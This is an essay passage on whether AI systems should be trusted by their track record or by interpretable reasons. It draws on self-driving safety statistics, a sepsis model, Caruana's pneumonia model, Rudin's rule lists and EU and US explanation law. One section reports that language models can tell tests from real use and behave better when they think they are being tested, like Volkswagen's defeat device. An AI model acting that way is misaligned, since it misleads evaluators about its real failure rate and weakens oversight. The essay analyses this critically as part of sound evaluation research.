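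Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to drive to establish a safety record. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years, and the company would surely have changed the software by then.

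The formula also depends on how people run the tests and which results they publish. If 3,000 test questions are really 100 questions in 30 wordings each, the record may be worth little more than 100 trials, which gives a limit of about 3%. If a company tests 20 models that each fail 0.1% of the time, on average one of them will get through 3,000 trials without a failure, and the company may be tempted to publish that result.

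An overall figure can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. If only 30 of the bank's 3,000 test cases were recent immigrants, the system could get all 30 right and still have a failure rate of up to 9.5% for that group.

### When the next case is unlike the tests

Bau (2017) objects in *In Code We Trust?* that no test can be thorough, because an input of only 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good reason not to promise that a model will never fail, but it doesn't refute the calculation above, which doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Similarly, a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a big country than for a small one.

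Bau's other, more serious objection is that a sample describes future cases only if the world stays the same, and people keep changing it. Adversaries also start looking for a new system's weaknesses as soon as it appears. Bau concludes that code should follow rules people can understand, so they can predict what it will do in untested situations. He concedes that tests would be enough in a small world that never changed.

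A model's record can fail to carry over even from one hospital to another. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to its developer, the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. At the University of Michigan's hospital the figure was 63%, where guessing would give 50%, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. They discovered this by testing the model's outputs, without having to explain them. Their result counts against trusting a record from elsewhere, but it also shows that a local record can expose the problem.

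Testing is less useful if a system behaves differently during tests. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a neural network could come to behave similarly without anyone intending it. Training rewards only what a model does during training, so it may produce a model that behaves well only when its situation resembles training or a test. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that advanced language models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In some experiments, models misbehaved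 less when they classified the situation as a test. It is unclear how much this has distorted published results.

If a model can detect tests, its record could be very misleading. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as real, never misbehaves in those it classifies as tests, and detects 99% of tests. Of 3,000 trials, it would mistake only about 30 for real cases, and only those could reveal the misbehaviour. The model would have a 74% chance of a clean record, from which testers would conclude that it fails less than 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the true rate.

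### Monitoring, limits and outside evaluation

Defenders of reliabilism can answer most of these objections by asking for a better record. For example, outside evaluators can write tests the developer has never seen, repeat them after every update, and report the failures as well as the successes. If they can also use transcripts of real conversations, they can make their tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. But they can't be sure they have succeeded, because a model may respond to differences they have missed.

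Another remedy is to keep monitoring the system after release. Monitoring covers the cases that arise in actual use, and it can accumulate trials quickly, since a system used a million times a day has three million trials in three days. Researchers at West Virginia University first noticed Volkswagen's excess emissions because they measured exhaust on the road.

Monitoring works only if someone can recognise a failure. A hospital soon learns that it has missed a case of sepsis, but a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to a small random sample of them, at some cost. Monitoring also requires that failures be small enough to recover from. In 2018 Hinton suggested treating AI systems like employees, who lose people's confidence if they repeatedly run into difficulties. That is reasonable for a system whose mistakes are small. By 2023 he had come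 to expect AI much more intelligent than people, and was asking "How do we survive that?" (Fortune, 2023). If the first failure may be a catastrophe, people can't wait for repeated failures before they withdraw their confidence.

Limits on use address that problem more directly. London wants regulators to limit each system to tasks on which developers have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. A bank could let its model score only applicants who resemble those in the tests and have a person assess everyone else. It could also let a model draft payments but not send them, which might make a failure rate of 0.1% tolerable.

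Such limits are harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because people buy it for whatever tasks come up. If a failure must not happen even once, nobody can collect the three million trials. Developers can deny the system the access it would need to cause such a failure, or look for evidence beyond its past behaviour, such as how it works.

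## The case for requiring reasons

Knowing how a system works can reveal faults that its track record doesn't show. The standard example is the pneumonia model that Rich Caruana studied before he debated LeCun. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate, but the researchers never tried it on patients because of a fault they found in a less accurate model.

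### The pneumonia model

The less accurate model was a set of rules that a program had learned from the same kind of records. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they thought it probably reflected a real pattern. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they reasoned that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and that hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, sometimes to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

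The rule therefore described the records accurately, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would endanger asthmatics by denying them the treatment that had kept their risk low.

Testing could not reveal this because the test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die when they get intensive care and 25% would die without it. If all the asthmatics in the test set had intensive care, a model that predicts 5% scores better than one that predicts 25%, even though 25% is the risk the hospital needs to know. A larger test set would only make the wrong answer look more certain. If the hospital used the model to decide on care, future cases would also differ from those in the test set.

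If the rules included this pattern, the network had almost certainly learned it too. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without asthmatics. They rejected it because they didn't know what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the logistic function. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

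This choice reduced accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. On one of the project's data sets, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, while on another the gap was about 0.02.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the second data set, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, with a newer kind of interpretable model. The model adds up a separate risk score for each fact, plus scores for ten pairs of facts, and people can view each of these 56 terms as a graph. It scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and Caruana says it was as accurate as the best of the old networks.

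The graphs again showed asthma lowering the risk, along with chest pain and chronic lung disease. Caruana also mentions heart disease. He believes the old network had also learned about chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew at the time because the rules didn't include them. The heart rate graph showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had entered normal rates as zero.

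A clinical trial would probably have exposed the asthma problem, but only after asthmatics had died. Someone who prefers to rely on records could point out that the researchers didn't need to understand the network's weights to find the problem. They could have switched the asthma entry on and off for each patient and watched the predicted risk. Doing this for all 46 facts and all 4,352 test patients takes about 200,000 runs, which is little work for a modern computer. So the example is a strong argument for finding out what a model has learned, and a weaker one for refusing to use any opaque model. This kind of search is much harder when the input is a photograph or a page of text, because there is no fixed list of facts to switch.

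In either case, somebody has to recognise the fault. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to predict costs should keep the asthma pattern, since it makes the predictions more accurate. Only people who knew about hospital care and the model's intended use could tell the pattern was dangerous. They might have missed a harmful pattern that looked medically plausible.

### Rudin's proposal

Rudin, who holds that explanations of opaque models are bound to be wrong somewhere, wants developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. Her best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

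- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A training algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, it adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

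Rudin reports that the three rules are as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial risk score ProPublica investigated, which uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors also create more opportunities for mistakes. If each entry on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

The comparison with COMPAS doesn't show that short rules can match a deep network, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones. The data may contain little that helps any method predict reoffending, since whether someone is arrested depends on many things that no form records. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was right only about 65% of the time, and that a formula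 using only age and the number of past convictions did equally well.

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. She says complex models often have no significant advantage on such data once analysts have prepared it well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

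Caruana and colleagues found something similar when they predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their interpretable model scored 0.7833, the best opaque one 0.7835, and logistic regression 0.7523. The data included thousands of facts about each patient, so nobody could keep the whole interpretable model in mind, but a doctor could look up the graph for any single fact.

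This is good evidence for tabular data, though much of it comes from people who develop interpretable models, and it doesn't show that accuracy never suffers. On one of the pneumonia data sets, the network far outperformed logistic regression. The newer interpretable models might have closed the gap, but Caruana and colleagues don't report testing this. For images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

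Rudin's evidence does not extend to large language models. Text has no columns with fixed meanings, and nobody has built an interpretable model that writes or answers questions nearly as well as they do. If Li is right that isolated facts don't compress, no short model could match them. But Rudin's argument applies to a bank that wants a language model to score loan applications, because the bank could probably get similar accuracy from a short scorecard.

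Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would forbid organisations to use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require them to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. She thinks companies need this pressure because they would struggle to charge much for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Neither law would stop people from using language models for tasks that no interpretable model can do.

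The weaker law seems easy to justify for structured data, where the effort of building an alternative is usually small compared with the harm a bad model can do. Companies might not try hard to build a good alternative, but competitors and researchers could embarrass them by building a better one.

### Reasons people can use

Caruana and Rudin want interpretable models mainly to prevent mistakes. Some philosophers argue that institutions owe people explanations for other reasons as well, so that even a very accurate model might not be enough.

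Kate Vredenburgh's "The Right to Explanation" bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. To do this, they need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and to know afterwards how the institution applied them so that they can object to mistakes. A borrower who knows that the bank counts missed payments can take care to pay on time. If the bank refuses her a loan because it wrongly recorded a payment as missed, she can get the error corrected only if she learns that this was the reason.

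The bank's record doesn't help her with either. Even if its model is right 99% of the time, she can't tell from that figure whether she is in the other 1% or what evidence she should collect.

A reason can help someone contest a decision even if it doesn't help them adapt. Rudin's three rules predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences because of his age and sex, neither of which he can change. But he can argue that a court should not hold his sex against him, an objection he would not know to make if the court gave him only a score.

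In "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation", Seth Lazar argues that political power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that the people who hold it are using it properly and have the authority to do so. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, and the computational tools they use to make them, to the community and not just to the person affected. A letter to one borrower wouldn't be enough. The public would also need to know what the bank's model is for, who approved it and what information it uses, and much of that is not in the model's weights.

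Hinton's objection that people also make up their reasons is weaker here than it may seem. If a parole board tells a prisoner that it refused him because he hasn't finished a course, he can finish the course and hold the board to what it said, whatever its members' real reasons were. But this works only if the board feels bound by its stated reason, and a model's next score doesn't depend on the reason given for the last one. If a bank attributes a borrower's low score to a debt that didn't affect it, the borrower can pay off the debt and get the same score again. So the faithfulness of an explanation probably matters more when the same model will make the next decision.

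Companies also object that people will game a system once they know how it works. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, because whatever someone does to improve her credit score should also make her a better risk. This is convincing for missed payments but less convincing for fraud detection, where the most useful clue may be a habit that criminals could easily drop.

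The hardest objection is that an opaque model may be more accurate, which benefits people too. A patient and a hospital both want a correct prediction, so the patient might reasonably accept a better one without an explanation. A borrower's interests partly conflict with the bank's, so she has more need for reasons she can use against it. Neither Vredenburgh's argument nor Lazar's shows how much accuracy people should give up to get reasons, though with structured data they may not have to give up any.

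### A formula is not an explanation in EU law

European law already gives some people a right to reasons, and in February 2025 judges had to decide what form those reasons must take. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score showing very good credit standing and said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data.

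An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more. A court in Vienna then appointed an expert, who thought CK should get at least her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have led to the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of other scores from the same calculation so she could check what the company told her. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required.

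The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The judges suggested that telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is a counterfactual explanation.

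A trace alone is not an explanation under this part of EU law. The judges required an explanation to be both short and understandable, so the judgment doesn't settle whether a trace fails because it is too long or because it is the wrong kind of thing. A formula as simple as "approve anyone who passes three tests" might be acceptable.

Rudin had written that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The judgment partly answers this, because the words "actually applied" rule out an account that is merely plausible. The judges also said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the good score it had shown CK and the assessment that led to her refusal.

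CK may still have to rely on officials to check whether the explanation is faithful. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it has to show that information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much she can see.

### The AI Act and American credit law

CK's right under the GDPR applies to decisions that computers make without human involvement. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, if these significantly affect someone. That person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation could easily fit on a page.

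It is unclear how useful this right is at the moment. The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, which legislators amended in July 2026, sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with most duties of their developers, until 2 December 2027 for many uses. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include credit assessment. Someone who was refused credit by a bank may therefore have a right to an explanation of high-risk systems before the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

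American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation that implements the Act requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that her score was too low. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant, but the reasons given must be the ones the lender used.

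*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) quotes a 2022 statement by Rohit Chopra, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that applicants keep their right to a specific explanation even if a company doesn't understand its own algorithm. The Act itself imposes the duty to give reasons, so a change of policy at the Bureau would not remove it.

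One way to choose the reasons, according to the commentary, is to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and name the factors on which she fell furthest short. This suits a scorecard that adds up points, but a neural network has no separate points to compare, so lenders who use one may turn to feature attributions such as Shapley values. In the example of the five tests, Shapley values were the same for two very different lending rules, so a lender could satisfy the four-reason format and still tell the applicant little about what would change the decision.

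### Short reasons that are also faithful

Zhong and colleagues show that a short reason can be completely faithful when the model is a set of rules. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than $5,000 or is unemployed, and an applicant meets both conditions. "You earn less than $5,000" is a sufficient reason and matches a rule the lender used. But it is incomplete, because her unemployment alone would have led to refusal, so Zhong and colleagues want lenders to add a notice that there may be other reasons. Without one, an applicant told only about her unemployment might find a job that pays $4,000 and be refused again.

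To make the model harder for competitors to copy, their method adds facts to the explanations that played no part in the decision, which makes them less useful to applicants. If the real rule is "income below $5,000", a lender might tell a 19-year-old that it refused her because she earns less than $5,000 and is 20 or younger. Zhong and colleagues count this explanation as faithful because it contains the whole rule, and everyone who meets both conditions is indeed refused. But she may well conclude that she will qualify when she turns 21. The kind of explanation that the EU judges suggested would help her more, because it would show that a change in her age alone makes no difference.

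Sufficient reasons are hard to find or confirm for a neural network, but anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual with one more run. A short legal explanation can therefore be faithful to an opaque model's outputs even if nobody understands how the network produces them.

The lender still chooses which counterfactual to mention, and could pick one that hides an embarrassing factor. An applicant whose debts and address both counted against her might hear only about the debts. To catch this, an authority would have to test changes the lender didn't mention, such as a different address.
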